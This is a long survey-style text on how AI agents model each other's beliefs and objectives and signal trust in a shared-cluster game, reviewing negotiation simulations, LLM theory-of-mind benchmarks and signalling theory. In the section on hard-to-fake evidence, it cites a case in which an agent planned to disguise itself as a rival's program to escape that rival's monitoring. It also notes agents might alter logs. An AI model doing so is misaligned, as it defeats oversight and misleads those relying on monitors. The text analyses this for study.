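### When deeper reasoning pays

*Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2022) uses simulations of a trading game called Colored Trails to test when the extra depth of reasoning helps. Players hand in coloured chips to move across a 5-by-5 board. A player earns 50 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for each square short of it, and earns 5 for each spare chip. Two rivals simultaneously offer to trade chips with a third player, the responder, who accepts the better offer or refuses both. Everyone can see the board, the chips and the goals.

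A zero-order agent learns from experience which offers the responder accepts. A first-order agent also predicts its rival's offer by imagining itself in the rival's position. A second-order agent considers that the rival may be doing the same, and so on up to the fourth order. After each game, the agents compare their predictions with the rival's offer and rely less on an order of reasoning that predicts badly.

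One of their examples shows how this helps. A first-order agent expects its rival to make one of two offers with equal probability. The responder would refuse one of them and gain 55 points from the other. If the agent also offered the responder 55 points, it would have a three-quarters chance of gaining 75, for an expected gain of 56.25. If it offered 60 instead, it would be certain to gain 70.

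This ability helped little when the agents played repeatedly on the same board with the same goals. Against a zero-order rival, a zero-order agent gained 14.8 points on average and a first-order agent 16.8. When every game had a new board, new chips and new goals, the zero-order agent gained nothing, because it could learn almost nothing about the next game from past ones, while the first-order agent gained 22.0. Second-order and third-order reasoning added further gains, mostly against rivals that also reasoned about others, but fourth-order reasoning added none. First-order and second-order reasoning also helped the responder, while third-order reasoning helped only the agent using it.

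In an earlier study by the same researchers, two agents took turns making offers on one board, and higher-order reasoning didn't raise their scores. De Weerd and colleagues suggest that the repeated offers gave simpler agents more chance to learn. By the same logic, agents that have just met would need to reason about each other, unlike agents that have shared a cluster for months, which might be able to rely on what they have already learned.

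These simulations probably make second-order reasoning look easier than it is. Every agent saw the same offers and responses, so each knew exactly what its rival had learned, whereas in the cluster, A doesn't know what B has seen.

### Inferring beliefs from behaviour

Inverse planning can be extended to estimate beliefs as well as objectives. Level-1 inference estimates what each agent wants, and assumes that the agents already know this about each other. Level-2 inference also estimates what each agent thinks the others want. (These levels describe what an observer estimates, and have nothing to do with the number of reasoning steps in level-k models.)

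Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives*, assume that each agent knows its own objective and has a single best guess about everyone else's. The agent combines these into an imagined game, finds an equilibrium of that game, and plays its own part. The outcome is made up of parts from different plans, so it need not be an equilibrium of any agent's imagined game, as *Stability Despite Misalignment* (2026) points out for similar systems.

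The observer works backward from the agents' movements. It tries a set of objectives for the agents, along with the agents' guesses about each other's objectives. It then solves the game each agent imagines it is playing, compares the resulting movements with the observed ones, adjusts the objectives and guesses to reduce the error, and repeats. With two agents, it has to estimate what each one wants and what each one thinks the other wants, which makes four unknowns instead of two.

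Khan and colleagues test this on two simulated cars travelling side by side on a two-lane road. Each car's goal is to be in the lane that car 1 already occupies. They have to stay at least 2 metres apart, so one must get ahead before car 2 can move over. Every 0.3 seconds, each car replans its next 1.5 seconds using its estimate of the other car's goal.

When both cars guessed correctly, car 2 changed lanes safely. Khan and colleagues then ran 64 simulations with different combinations of guesses. Some moderate errors did no harm, while others led to aggressive manoeuvres. Larger errors often left the cars deadlocked side by side, though in some intermediate cases the deadlock eventually resolved. In the case they examine most closely, car 1 thought that car 2 preferred the other lane, so it had no reason to make room.

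Level-1 inference can easily misread this scene because it assumes that the cars know each other's targets. Two cars that knew they wanted the same lane would normally have settled who went first, so if they stay side by side, an observer would naturally conclude that each wants to stay in its own lane. The observer would then expect neither to change lanes, and would be wrong as soon as car 2 found an opening.

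For a simpler class of games, Khan and colleagues derive a minimum error for level-1 inference that depends on how differently the agents see the game. Level-2 inference can always fit the data at least as well as level-1 inference, because the latter is the special case in which everyone sees the same game. A better fit alone therefore doesn't show that the inferred beliefs are correct.

In the lane-change test, the observer saw the cars' positions with some noise and started by assuming that every target was the middle of the road. Early on, both methods wrongly placed the cars' own targets near the middle. Level-2 inference also wrongly attributed the deadlock to each car thinking the other was heading for the middle. Both methods eventually identified the true targets. Level-2 inference also identified car 2's mistaken belief about car 1, but only once car 2 had begun to change lanes,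 which was too late to help an observer break the deadlock.

The fitting problem is difficult partly because it is non-convex. A convex problem is shaped like a bowl, so a search that keeps going downhill will reach the best answer. The error, or loss, halfway between two candidate answers is also never higher than the average of their losses. Khan and colleagues give a counterexample with two agents and two time steps. Two candidates have losses of 0.0612 and 0.6025, which average about 0.332, but the candidate halfway between them has a loss of 0.4041. A downhill search may therefore settle on different answers depending on where it starts.

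Both candidates in the counterexample described everyone's beliefs correctly and differed only in agent 1's objective, so the problem would remain even if the observer knew what the agents believed.

Khan and colleagues leave open how to weigh competing explanations. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (2026) partly addresses this by estimating a probability distribution over agents' hidden objectives instead of a single best fit. In its experiments, this led to safer decisions without making the agents less efficient. A similar distribution over agents' beliefs about each other would let an observer consider several explanations of a deadlock at once.

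Some beliefs can't be recovered from behaviour because they no longer affect it. Once the cars had separated, car 1's belief about where car 2 wanted to go made no difference to its driving, so the estimate of that belief never fully reached the true value. The problem is more extreme in the cluster game, where an exploiter attacks no matter what it expects A to do, so its behaviour reveals nothing about its beliefs. A cooperator's behaviour reveals only which side of the threshold its belief is on, so a suspicion of 40% looks the same as one of 90%.

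Even so, allowing for B's beliefs about A can greatly change what A concludes from an attack. Suppose A starts with a probability of 0.2 that B is an exploiter and, for simplicity, B never makes mistakes. If A assumes that only exploiters attack, a single attack makes A certain that B is an exploiter. If A thinks that a quarter of cooperators in B's position would have attacked because they believed A was a threat, the probability rises only to 0.5.

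The method can't fully represent A's position in the example that opened this section, because each agent imagines a game in which the other agents know what it wants. An observer could use the method to represent B's mistaken belief that A is an exploiter. But A attacks because it knows B believes this, and representing that knowledge would require another level of belief.

### Learning to adapt to a partner

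Agents may also learn to influence a partner's expectations without explicitly calculating them. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks to play the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each of 100 rounds, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other loses 1. Two exploiters that repeatedly shared a cluster would face a similar problem, since both prefer mutual restraint to mutual attack.

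Each network played half of its games against another learning network. In the other half, its opponent followed a fixed rule consisting of five randomly chosen probabilities: one for cooperating in the first round, and one for cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The networks weren't told which kind of opponent they faced, so they had to infer this from its moves.

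Networks trained this way learned to cooperate with each other. They ended up defecting when Weis and colleagues either removed the fixed-rule opponents from training or kept the mixture but identified the opponent at the start of each game.

Further experiments suggest why. A network trained only against fixed-rule opponents learned to identify each one during the game and switch to the best response. This kind of adaptation, which doesn't change the network's weights, is called in-context learning. Weis and colleagues then froze this network and trained a new one against it. The new network learned extortion, meaning that it made cooperation the frozen network's best response while keeping more than an equal share of the points. When two extorting networks played each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation during the game, and further training reinforced the change. In the mixed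 training, the fixed-rule opponents keep the networks adaptable, which lets each one influence the other.

With one of the two training methods Weis and colleagues used, some pairs of extorting networks began to cooperate but later fell back into mutual defection. Their results come from a single game with 100 rounds. They expect the same mechanism to work in much larger models, which already learn in context and train on varied data, but they didn't test any. The mechanism also needs repeated play, so it would not help two agents that choose only once whether to hold back or attack.

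## Checking whether an agent really models the other

The scores of the small networks that learned to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can't show whether they modeled their opponents. In the cluster game, a cooperator that holds back against everyone earns 4 points from every peaceful partner, and an agent that understood those partners perfectly would earn no more from them. To find out whether an agent models its partner, a tester has to examine how the agent gets from the evidence to its move.

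For the cluster game, the test could go like this:

1. Let A watch a partner whose behaviour the tester controls. Before A moves, ask it how likely the partner is to hold back.
2. Score A's answer against the true probability, which the tester knows from having set it.
3. Let A move, and compare the move with the best response to A's own answer.
4. Replace the partner with one that behaves differently, and see whether A's answer and A's move both change.

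The usual score in step 2 is the squared error. Suppose A is a cooperator and its partner holds back with a probability of 0.95. If A answers 0.7, the squared error is 0.0625, but A still makes the right move because its answer is above 2/3. If the true probability is 0.7 and A answers 0.6, the squared error is 0.01, but A attacks and scores 2.7 points on average instead of 2.8. Researchers call this 0.1-point loss regret. The more accurate answer led to higher regret, so the tester needs to measure both squared error and regret.

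Step 3 exposes an agent that answers 0.9 and then attacks, because the attack wasn't based on its answer. An agent that always answers 0.95 and holds back will pass the first three steps whenever its partner happens to be peaceful, but step 4 exposes it. The tester also needs a baseline, because an agent that answers 0.5 every time has learned nothing but will still have a small squared error if the true probabilities are all close to 0.5.

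### Predicting rock without playing paper

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Adapt to Other Agents In-Context?*, named the two abilities that steps 2 and 3 separate. Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict another agent's behaviour, or the beliefs and intentions behind it. Functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt one's own behaviour rationally to such predictions. They measured the first by the share of moves a model predicted correctly, and the second by regret:

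regret = sum over all rounds of (score of the best response to this partner − the agent's own score)

The simplest experiment by Riemer and colleagues was 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. If the opponent always plays rock, a model should notice within a few rounds and play paper from then on. They asked each model for its predictions of the opponent's moves separately from its own moves, so they could also calculate what its regret would have been if it had acted on those predictions.

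| Player | Opponent's moves predicted correctly | Regret per round | Regret per round if it had followed its predictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Playing the three moves equally often gives up about one point per round against this opponent, so Llama 2 did roughly as badly as a random player even though it predicted nearly every move. Playing them equally often is the equilibrium strategy of rock-paper-scissors and the safest choice against an unknown opponent, but this opponent was predictable by round 20.

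Better predictions wouldn't have fixed this. When Riemer and colleagues told a later model, Llama 3 70B, what its opponent was about to play, its regret was still 0.24 per round, about three times that of the simple program. They attribute this to the difficulty of reasoning over a long prompt. In the prisoner's dilemma, when the prompt included the partner's next move and an instruction to maximize reward, removing either the record of past rounds or the table of payoffs cut Llama 3's regret from 0.77 to less than 0.25.

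The literal score also depended on the prompt. Mixtral's accuracy in rock-paper-scissors fell from 96.7% to 33.5%, no better than chance, when it had to reason step by step before predicting. A tester who used only one prompt could have concluded either that the model predicts well or that it can't predict at all.

All of these models date from 2023 and 2024, and at least one newer model does not make this mistake in a simple game. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to forecast an opponent's next move and then choose its own. The model made 54 decisions in each of three answer formats, and every choice was the best response to its forecast. In an older run, Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, named a best move that fitted its own prediction in only 394 of 1,000 decisions in one role, but in 959 of 1,000 in the other. The check on GPT-5.4 was small and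 used recorded games, so the model's choices had no effect on later rounds.

### Inferring a belief and using one

The game in that study was repeated hide-and-seek with two hiding places. In each round, the seeker gained a point for choosing the same place as the hider and lost one otherwise, and the hider's points were reversed. The opponents were programs with known rules. The simplest tracked how often the model chose each place, and others were built on the assumption that the model was learning about them. Xie and colleagues therefore knew, in every round, how likely the opponent was to choose each place and what it predicted the model would do.

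GPT-5.4 had trouble using its opponent's moves to infer what the opponent expected. Over 216 decisions from 24 recorded matches, its forecasts of the opponent's moves had an average squared error of 0.064. When it was also asked to report the opponent's expectation, the error was 0.059, but this difference could be due to chance. Its reports of that expectation had an average error of 0.027, while a constant answer of 50% would have had an error of 0.013. A predictor trained on other matches forecast the opponent's moves from the same observations with an error of 0.019. The observations therefore contained much more information than GPT-5.4 extracted, although the predictor had been trained on this particular game.

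Xie and colleagues then told GPT-5.4 what the opponent really expected. On a set of 54 decisions, its forecast error fell from 0.043 to 0.015, and it chose the best move 96% of the time, up from 67%. With shuffled expectations, it chose worse than it did with its own estimates, so the benefit came from the correct content and not from having an extra number in the prompt. Given the opponent's exact rules, GPT-5.4 also calculated the next-move probabilities almost perfectly in 52 of 54 cases, so its weak point was inferring the opponent's belief about it rather than doing the arithmetic. This kind of second-order belief can make two cooperators attack each other.

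The same study shows that questioning an agent can change the behaviour being tested. When GPT-5.4 had to estimate the opponent's strategy and next move before acting, it gained 9 points per 50-round match as the hider against one of the more sophisticated opponents. When Qwen2.5-32B had to do the same against an opponent that repeated winning moves and switched after losing ones, it lost 27 points as the seeker and 32 as the hider, though the compared runs also differed in other ways. A tester can avoid this problem by questioning a copy of the agent while the original plays on.

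### Winning without understanding

A model can also improve its play without learning to predict its opponent well. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on examples of good moves in hide-and-seek, and its scores rose in both roles. But on six recorded matches, its forecasts had an average squared error of 0.131, worse than the 0.052 from always forecasting 50%. With only two options, any forecast on the right side of 50% leads to the best move, even if the number is far off. Testing a model against a different opponent can expose this kind of narrow skill. A model trained by trial and error earned 38 points per match as the seeker against the opponent that repeats winning moves, but lost about 9 per match against GPT-5.4.

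Scores are even harder to interpret in games with several players. In Among Us, hidden impostors try to kill the crewmates, who try to finish their tasks or vote the impostors out. *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) ran 8,718 text-based games with 21 models from seven families. At the start and end of every meeting, each surviving player gave a probability that each of the others was an impostor.

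When different models played each other, success as a crewmate had a correlation of 0.81 with accurate beliefs. Success as an impostor had a correlation of only 0.22 with the ability to lower the crewmates' suspicion. When models played against copies of themselves, the average meeting increased suspicion of the impostors for all 21 models. They won by killing efficiently and staying alive. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) likewise found, across 1,100 games, that deception rarely improved win rates.

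The number of impostors also mattered. In the games between copies, crewmates won more than 90% of the time against one impostor, but four crewmates facing two impostors won only 46% of the time. The average accuracy of their beliefs, measured as 1 minus the squared error, fell from 0.87 to 0.75 with the extra impostor.

A score of 0.75 is poor, although Mirakhor describes detection as solved. A crewmate who ignored all the evidence and gave each of five other players a 40% chance of being one of the two impostors would score 0.76. The average includes some very small models, but the simulator helped even those by checking players' claims about where they had been and flagging the lies. Mirakhor also found the reported beliefs well calibrated, meaning that players were right about as often as their stated probabilities implied. This suggests that players reported their beliefs honestly, but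 not that they could tell who the impostors were, since a crewmate who always answers 40% is also perfectly calibrated.

An impostor has a reason to misreport its beliefs, since its answers may be part of its cover story. So for the 11 models with public weights, Mirakhor also asked each model whether each player was the impostor and recorded the probability it gave to answering yes. A tester could do the same with any agent whose internal probabilities they can access.

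A team's score depends on other skills as well as on how well its agents model each other. In the card game Hanabi, players cooperate to build stacks of cards in order, but can see everyone's cards except their own, so they depend on hints. *LLM-HANABI* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models, each playing 30 to 50 games as a team of five copies. The player giving a hint wrote down its reason and how it expected the recipient to interpret the hint. The recipient wrote down what it thought the hint meant, and another language model judged how well these statements matched.

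Across the 14 models, game scores correlated at 0.76 with how accurately recipients read hints and at 0.58 with how accurately players predicted those readings. Liang and colleagues conclude that teams benefit more from interpreting a partner than from predicting the partner's interpretation. With so few models, the gap between the correlations could easily be chance, and more capable models would probably do better on all three measures anyway. Some models also don't fit the pattern. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-8B read hints about equally well, at 82 out of 100, but their teams scored 7 and 23 out of 100 in the game. The best team, made up of copies of DeepSeek-R1, scored only 30 in the game despite scoring 87 for reading hints.

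### Knowing what a partner knows

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares what agents say about each other's knowledge with how they act on the same tasks. The agents move objects around a simulated house. Each can enter only some of the rooms, holds private information, and can send only a few messages. For example, one agent might know which cabinet an object belongs on, while only its partner can reach that cabinet. The study includes only tasks that agents could complete when they were told everything, so a failure should come from handling private information rather than from being unable to carry out the task. At the end of each run, the agents answer questions about what the others knew.

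Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and versions of Gemini, attempted each task three times. On the hard set, no model completed any task in all three runs. On average across single runs, the models completed the tasks about 5% of the time but answered the questions about knowledge correctly 45% of the time.

On the standard set, the gap disappeared for some models and reversed for others. Gemini-Pro completed 39% of its runs and answered correctly in 28%, while GPT-5.4 scored 17.5% on both. Juneja and colleagues built new tasks mostly from examples that current models had failed, with a higher share of failures for the hard set. Selecting for failed actions makes low completion rates likely, so the hard set probably exaggerates how much better models are at reporting than at acting.

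The individual failures are informative whatever the size of the gap. Juneja and colleagues manually checked 40 failures and attributed 37 to coordination problems, such as withholding information or ignoring what a partner could do. In one, an agent knew the right cabinet but told its partners only after they had put the object on the wrong one.

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) removed the house and the messages. Its game depends on a Schelling point, a choice that people who can't communicate settle on because it stands out to all of them. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same list of four words, and they win if they pick the same word. For a tailor and a surgeon, the words are "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches".

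The expected choice depends on what each player knows about the other. If both know each other's profession, "stitches" suits both. If the tailor knows about the surgeon but the surgeon doesn't know about the tailor, the surgeon will pick "scalpel", so the tailor should too. If neither knows the other's profession, both should ignore their own and pick "bicycle". The instructions tell the players which situation they are in.

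Across 1,260 games with 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice almost every time in the first two situations. In the second, most other models did so in only 20% to 30% of games, usually because the better-informed player didn't account for how little its partner knew. That is still better than chance, since two players guessing at random would both pick a given word in only one of 16 games on average. When neither player knew the other's profession, even Gemini 3.1 Pro did poorly unless the instructions told it to think about the other player. Gemini also wrote the word lists, which may have given it an advantage.

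### Missing ability or missing use

Researchers disagree about whether such failures show that models can't work out what others think or that they don't use what they have worked out. Riemer et al. and Juneja et al. emphasize the failure to use it. Rocca et al. found both problems, but mostly saw models lose track of who knew what, especially when only one player knew the other's profession.

Riemer and colleagues' case is strong for the older models, whose predictions were good enough to remove nearly all of their regret. The household tasks are less conclusive because Juneja and colleagues asked their questions after the action was over, when an agent might have learned from its own failure what its partner hadn't known. A correct answer at that point doesn't show that the agent had the belief when it needed it, so the questions should come before the move.

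Giving the agent the correct belief, as Xie and colleagues did, shows more cleanly whether it fails at inferring beliefs or at using them. If the agent then plays well, it can use the belief, so its problem was inferring it. By this test, GPT-5.4's main problem in hide-and-seek was inference. But an agent in hide-and-seek has almost nothing to do between forming a belief and acting on it, whereas an agent in the house must also decide whom to tell, when, and with which of its few messages. The same model could easily fail at inferring beliefs in hide-and-seek and at using them in the house.

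A model can also fall in between, able to form a useful belief but doing so only when asked. This could explain why GPT-5.4 did better as the hider when it had to make predictions first, and why Gemini needed a reminder to consider the other player.

Researchers also disagree about text puzzles such as the Sally-Anne test. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the question is where Sally will look when she returns. Critics object that models have seen many similar stories in training and may recognize the pattern without tracking anyone's beliefs. Two members of Rocca's team earlier reported that language models perform as well as adults on harder questions of this kind. They and their colleagues now suggest that familiar story patterns may partly explain such results.

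Puzzles are useful because they have definite answers and a model can't fail them by getting lost in a kitchen or running out of messages. A puzzle that is really new to the model can measure literal theory of mind, but not functional theory of mind, because the model doesn't have to act on its answer. The word game is also a short written puzzle with a fixed solution. It tests more than Sally-Anne does because the model has to make its own choice, and the right choice depends on what each player knows, even when the words stay the same.

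### Keeping and scoring hypotheses

One remedy is to make the agent write down its beliefs about its partner and check them against what the partner does. Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, built such an agent on GPT-4, which is now an old model. It writes several hypotheses about another agent's strategy in plain language, such as "always plays rock". It then predicts the other agent's next move under each hypothesis and updates that hypothesis's value *V*:

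new *V* = *V* + 0.3 × (*r* − *V*)

where *r* is 1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. Once a hypothesis reaches 0.7, the agent plans around it. Starting from zero, this takes four correct predictions in a row. A single mistake at that point lowers the value to 0.23, and the agent goes back to looking for a better explanation. Unlike Bayes' rule, the formula gives more weight to recent moves, which helps when the other agent changes its strategy.

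Cross and colleagues tested the agent in 30 scenarios across four games. It beat the other language-model agents in most of them, and in three of the games it also beat agents that had trained for a billion steps or more. One of those trained agents won overall in the prisoner's dilemma, partly because it moved around the map more efficiently.

The researchers then tested the agent with parts removed in a version of rock-paper-scissors. GPT-4 only sometimes found the right hypothesis by reasoning alone. Scoring the hypotheses improved its results, and showing it the best ones so far to refine helped most against an opponent that always played the best response to the agent's previous move. Keeping any earlier hypotheses, instead of only the latest, made the biggest improvement. Keeping more than three added little, and keeping more than five may have done harm. Without the prompts to reason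 about the opponent's strategy, the agent still did well against adaptive opponents but struggled against ones that never changed. These comparisons rest on only five episodes each.

Scoring an agent's reports probably matters more than recording them. In a small trial by Xie and colleagues, letting GPT-5.4 keep its earlier reports did not consistently improve its forecasts, but it got no feedback on which reports had been right.

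The method needs several rounds of evidence, and the agent scored about zero or lost points until it had a reliable hypothesis. In the cluster game, A may not survive being wrong for four rounds. Like inverse planning, the method can't distinguish an exploiter from a frightened cooperator if both would keep attacking.

### Testing for objectives

Most of these experiments leave out the question a cooperator most needs to answer, which is what the other agent wants.

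| Study | What the agent had to infer | What was known about objectives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Riemer and colleagues | The next move | The payoffs were in the instructions |
| Xie and colleagues | The next move and what the opponent expected | Each side knew that the other wanted the opposite |
| Liang and colleagues | The reason for a hint | All players shared one objective |
| Juneja and colleagues | What partners knew | All tasks had a shared goal, and half also had private ones |
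| Rocca and colleagues | What the partner knew and would choose | Both players shared one objective |
| Cross and colleagues | Mainly the other agent's strategy | The rules of the game were in the instructions |
| Mirakhor | Which players were impostors | Two known objectives, with each player's hidden |

Only Among Us directly tests beliefs about objectives, because a player's role determines its objective. But its players know that only two objectives are possible, as A does in the cluster game.

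The same procedure would work for objectives if the tester wrote B's instructions and so knew its type. Even a perfect answer would often be uncertain. In the earlier example, 43% of the agents that request administrator rights are exploiters. If A answers 0.43 after each request, its average squared error is about 0.24, and it could not do better with the evidence it has. If it declares every such agent an exploiter, the error is 0.57. The tester should therefore compare A's answers with the best answers possible from the evidence, over many games, and not mark A down for failing to identify a single exploiter.

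In the last step, the tester would change only B's payoff for attacking an agent that holds back, from 3 to 5, and keep its name, tone and stated task the same. If this makes B request administrator rights more often, A's estimates should rise in the games where it does and stay the same in games where B behaves identically under both payoffs. If A's estimate changes when only B's name does, A is responding to something other than B's objective.

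## Sending signals and deciding which to believe

When B's actions leave its objective unclear, B can tell A what it wants, but in the cluster game this message won't help A tell whether B is a cooperator or an exploiter. Both types score more if A holds back, whatever they do themselves, so both will send whichever message makes A most likely to hold back.

Cheap talk consists of messages that use no resources to send, bind nobody and cannot be verified. *Cheap Talk* (Sobel, 2007) gives two conditions that such messages must meet to convey anything. The sender's possible types must want different responses from the receiver, and the sender and receiver must have some interest in common. The cluster game fails the first condition. So does a job interview, because skilled and unskilled applicants all want the higher wage.

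Talk about intentions has a similar problem. Suppose A and B already know that they are both cooperators, and B announces that it will hold back. In *Signaling Games*, Sobel (2007) mentions an argument by the economist Robert Aumann that such an announcement isn't credible in a game like this one. If B attacks, it scores 3 when A holds back but only 2 when A attacks too, so B would make the same announcement even if it meant to attack. But if B expects A to believe the announcement, B does best by holding back, which earns it 4. The announcement can therefore work if both agents expect it to. If A ignores every message, B has no reason to choose its messages carefully. This is also an equilibrium, and it exists even when the two agents want exactly the same thing.

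### Why honest messages are vague

In many exchanges, the agents' interests are partly shared and partly opposed. Suppose A schedules jobs on the cluster, and B knows the share *t* of the cluster that its job needs. A wants to give the job exactly *t*, while B wants slightly more, *t* + *b*, where *b* is B's bias. Each agent loses the square of the difference between the share A grants and the share that agent wanted. A considers every *t* from 0 to 1 equally likely.

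If A believed B's exact figures, B would add *b* to each one. A would learn to subtract *b*, and B would then add more. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that in any equilibrium, B in effect reports only which of several intervals contains *t*. A then grants the midpoint of that interval, which is the average need of the jobs in it.

The boundaries between the intervals have to satisfy one condition. If B's need lies exactly on a boundary, B must be indifferent between the two shares it could get, or jobs near the boundary would switch to the other message. B's preferred share, *t* + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints, which makes each interval 4*b* longer than the one below it. If the shortest interval has length *s*, then *N* intervals fill the whole range when

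*N* × *s* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* = 1

Since *s* has to be positive, the largest possible *N* is the largest whole number for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is below 1.

| B's bias *b* | Most messages A can usefully distinguish | Boundaries between them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 1 | None |

With a bias of 0.05, A receives the same message for a job that needs half the cluster as for one that needs nearly all of it, and gives either one about 73% of the cluster. With a bias of 0.25 or more, A learns nothing from the message.

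These are upper limits, so agents may use fewer messages. Crawford and Sobel show that, under some further assumptions, both sides expect to do best with the largest possible number of messages. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem is correct.

A can avoid some of the vagueness by asking B to compare its needs. If B has two jobs, it may be able to tell A credibly that the first needs more than the second, even when A couldn't believe a figure for either, because exaggerating the first job's needs would leave less for the second. Sobel credits this result to Chakraborty and Harbaugh, who show that it holds under certain conditions.

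An unreliable channel can also help. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) gives an example with a bias of 0.1. When every message arrives intact, A can distinguish two intervals and loses 0.0308 on average. When a random message replaces one in every 126, there is an equilibrium with three intervals in which A loses 0.0300. A allows for the chance that a low report is an error, so it grants somewhat more than the report alone would justify. This is closer to what B wanted, so B has less reason to exaggerate. The improvement here is tiny, but noise also makes some communication possible for biases between 0.25 and 0.5, where a reliable channel allows none.

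### Paying for trust

A message that takes effort or resources to send can distinguish honest senders from dishonest ones if sending it is harder for the dishonest ones. In the standard example, which Sobel attributes to Michael Spence, employers treat education as a sign of ability because able workers find an education easier to get.

In the cluster game, suppose A doubts B enough to attack, so that both agents would score 2. If B convinces A that it is a cooperator, A will hold back. A cooperator would then score 4, a gain of 2, while an exploiter would attack and score 5, a gain of 3. Because exploiters gain more from being trusted, a signal that requires both types to give up the same number of points can't single out the cooperators. Both types would send the signal if it took less than 2 points, neither would if it took more than 3, and only exploiters would in between. An agent that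 gave up 2.5 points to prove its good intentions would therefore show that it was an exploiter.

The signal works only if sending it takes less than 2 points from a cooperator and more than 3 from an exploiter. Giving up the means to attack might meet this condition. Suppose B permanently surrenders its administrator rights. A cooperator loses a convenient way to clear stuck jobs, worth perhaps half a point. An exploiter loses 1 point in this game, because it now has to share (4) instead of taking advantage (5), plus whatever it hoped to take from other agents later. If those later gains are worth more than 2 points, its total loss exceeds 3 and it won't copy the signal. If they are worth less, it will, and A would then be wrong about B's type but still safe from B.

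B takes the larger risk, since it will score 0 if A is an exploiter. If disarming subtracts half a point, a cooperator should disarm only if it puts the chance that A is a cooperator and will respond by holding back above 62.5%. At exactly 62.5%, the expected score from disarming is 4 × 0.625 − 0.5 = 2 points, the same as from mutual attack.

Costly signals are also wasteful. In the standard models that Sobel reviews, most senders who use them to reveal their type end up worse off than if the receiver had already known it. How costly the signal must be depends on which types are possible, not on how common they are, so honest senders need just as costly a signal when one sender in a thousand is a liar as when half are. In the cluster game, cooperators can hold back without any signal when exploiters are rare enough that each agent's doubt is below 1/3, as long as they expect each other to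 hold back.

### Evidence that is hard to fake

The political scientist Robert Jervis, who studied how states judge each other's intentions, distinguished signals from indices. He used "signal" more narrowly than usual, for statements and actions that get their meaning from convention, such as a promise not to invade. A liar can produce these as easily as an honest sender. An index is evidence that observers believe because they think it would be hard to fake, such as a border with no troops in sight. But observers can be wrong about how hard something is to fake, and a deceiver will look for ways to fake the indices they trust most.

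Software agents have a few possible indices. The most direct is B's instructions, if B discloses them. A would need to know that the disclosed instructions are real and complete, and that nobody will change them before B acts. Even then, they reveal only part of B's objective, because the rest comes from its training.

Verified code is stronger evidence. A trusted chip can sign a fingerprint of the software it is running, and A can compare this with the fingerprint of the software B claims to run. If B is a short program, A can read it to check whether it contains a command to stop other users' processes. If B is a language model, the fingerprint identifies a file containing billions of numbers, and nobody can yet reliably infer an objective from them. Testing a copy of the model helps only to the extent that the tests cover the inputs B later receives.

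The cluster's permission settings may be a better index than anything about B's mind. If the operating system doesn't let B stop A's processes, B's objective matters much less. But this depends on B having no way around the restriction, which B can't prove. Sobel notes that a pianist can show that she plays at least as well as she just did, but not that she can't play better, because she might be playing badly on purpose. Likewise, an agent's failure to break into a system doesn't show that it can't.

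Logs of past behaviour show what B did in earlier situations, but as we saw, months of peaceful sharing reveal little about what an agent would do under threat. B might also show only the flattering entries, or alter the logs if it has access to them. A program's reports about itself are especially easy to fake. In an experiment on conflicting instructions, described in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), one agent planned to make its program identify itself as a rival's so that the rival's monitoring would leave it alone.

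A clean record is also weaker evidence about an agent than about a person. Anthropic points out that agents have no reputation to lose and that anyone running an agent can copy or repurpose it. An agent that misbehaved could return under a new name with an empty log, and an agent with an excellent log could be working under new instructions.

An imperfect index can still be useful. Suppose every cooperator can show a certificate, and some exploiters can forge one. If A starts with a probability of 0.4 that B is an exploiter, seeing the certificate lowers this to 1/3 even if three-quarters of exploiters can forge it. If A starts at 0.8, seeing the certificate lowers the probability to 1/3 or less only if at most one in eight exploiters can forge it.

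Once some agents can prove their good intentions, the silence of others becomes evidence. Sobel describes how this can force everyone to disclose. The type with the most to gain discloses first, which makes the remaining types look worse, so the next one discloses too, until all have. But a cooperator may have to stay silent because its user's instructions are confidential. If A starts with a doubt of 0.2 and half of cooperators disclose, its doubt about a silent agent rises to 1/3, which is just low enough for A to hold back. If 60% disclose, its doubt rises to 0.38 and it attacks silent agents, including cooperators that couldn't disclose.

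### When messages go missing

Even perfect proof of an agent's objective has to arrive, and the sender has to know that it did. In *The Electronic Mail Game*, Rubinstein (1989) describes two players who want to coordinate, but only one of them learns which of two games they are playing. That player's computer automatically emails the news to the other's, and the two computers acknowledge each other's messages until one gets lost. However many messages arrive, the players still lack common knowledge of the news, which would require that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. As a result, in this game they never risk the action that would be best for them if they both took it.

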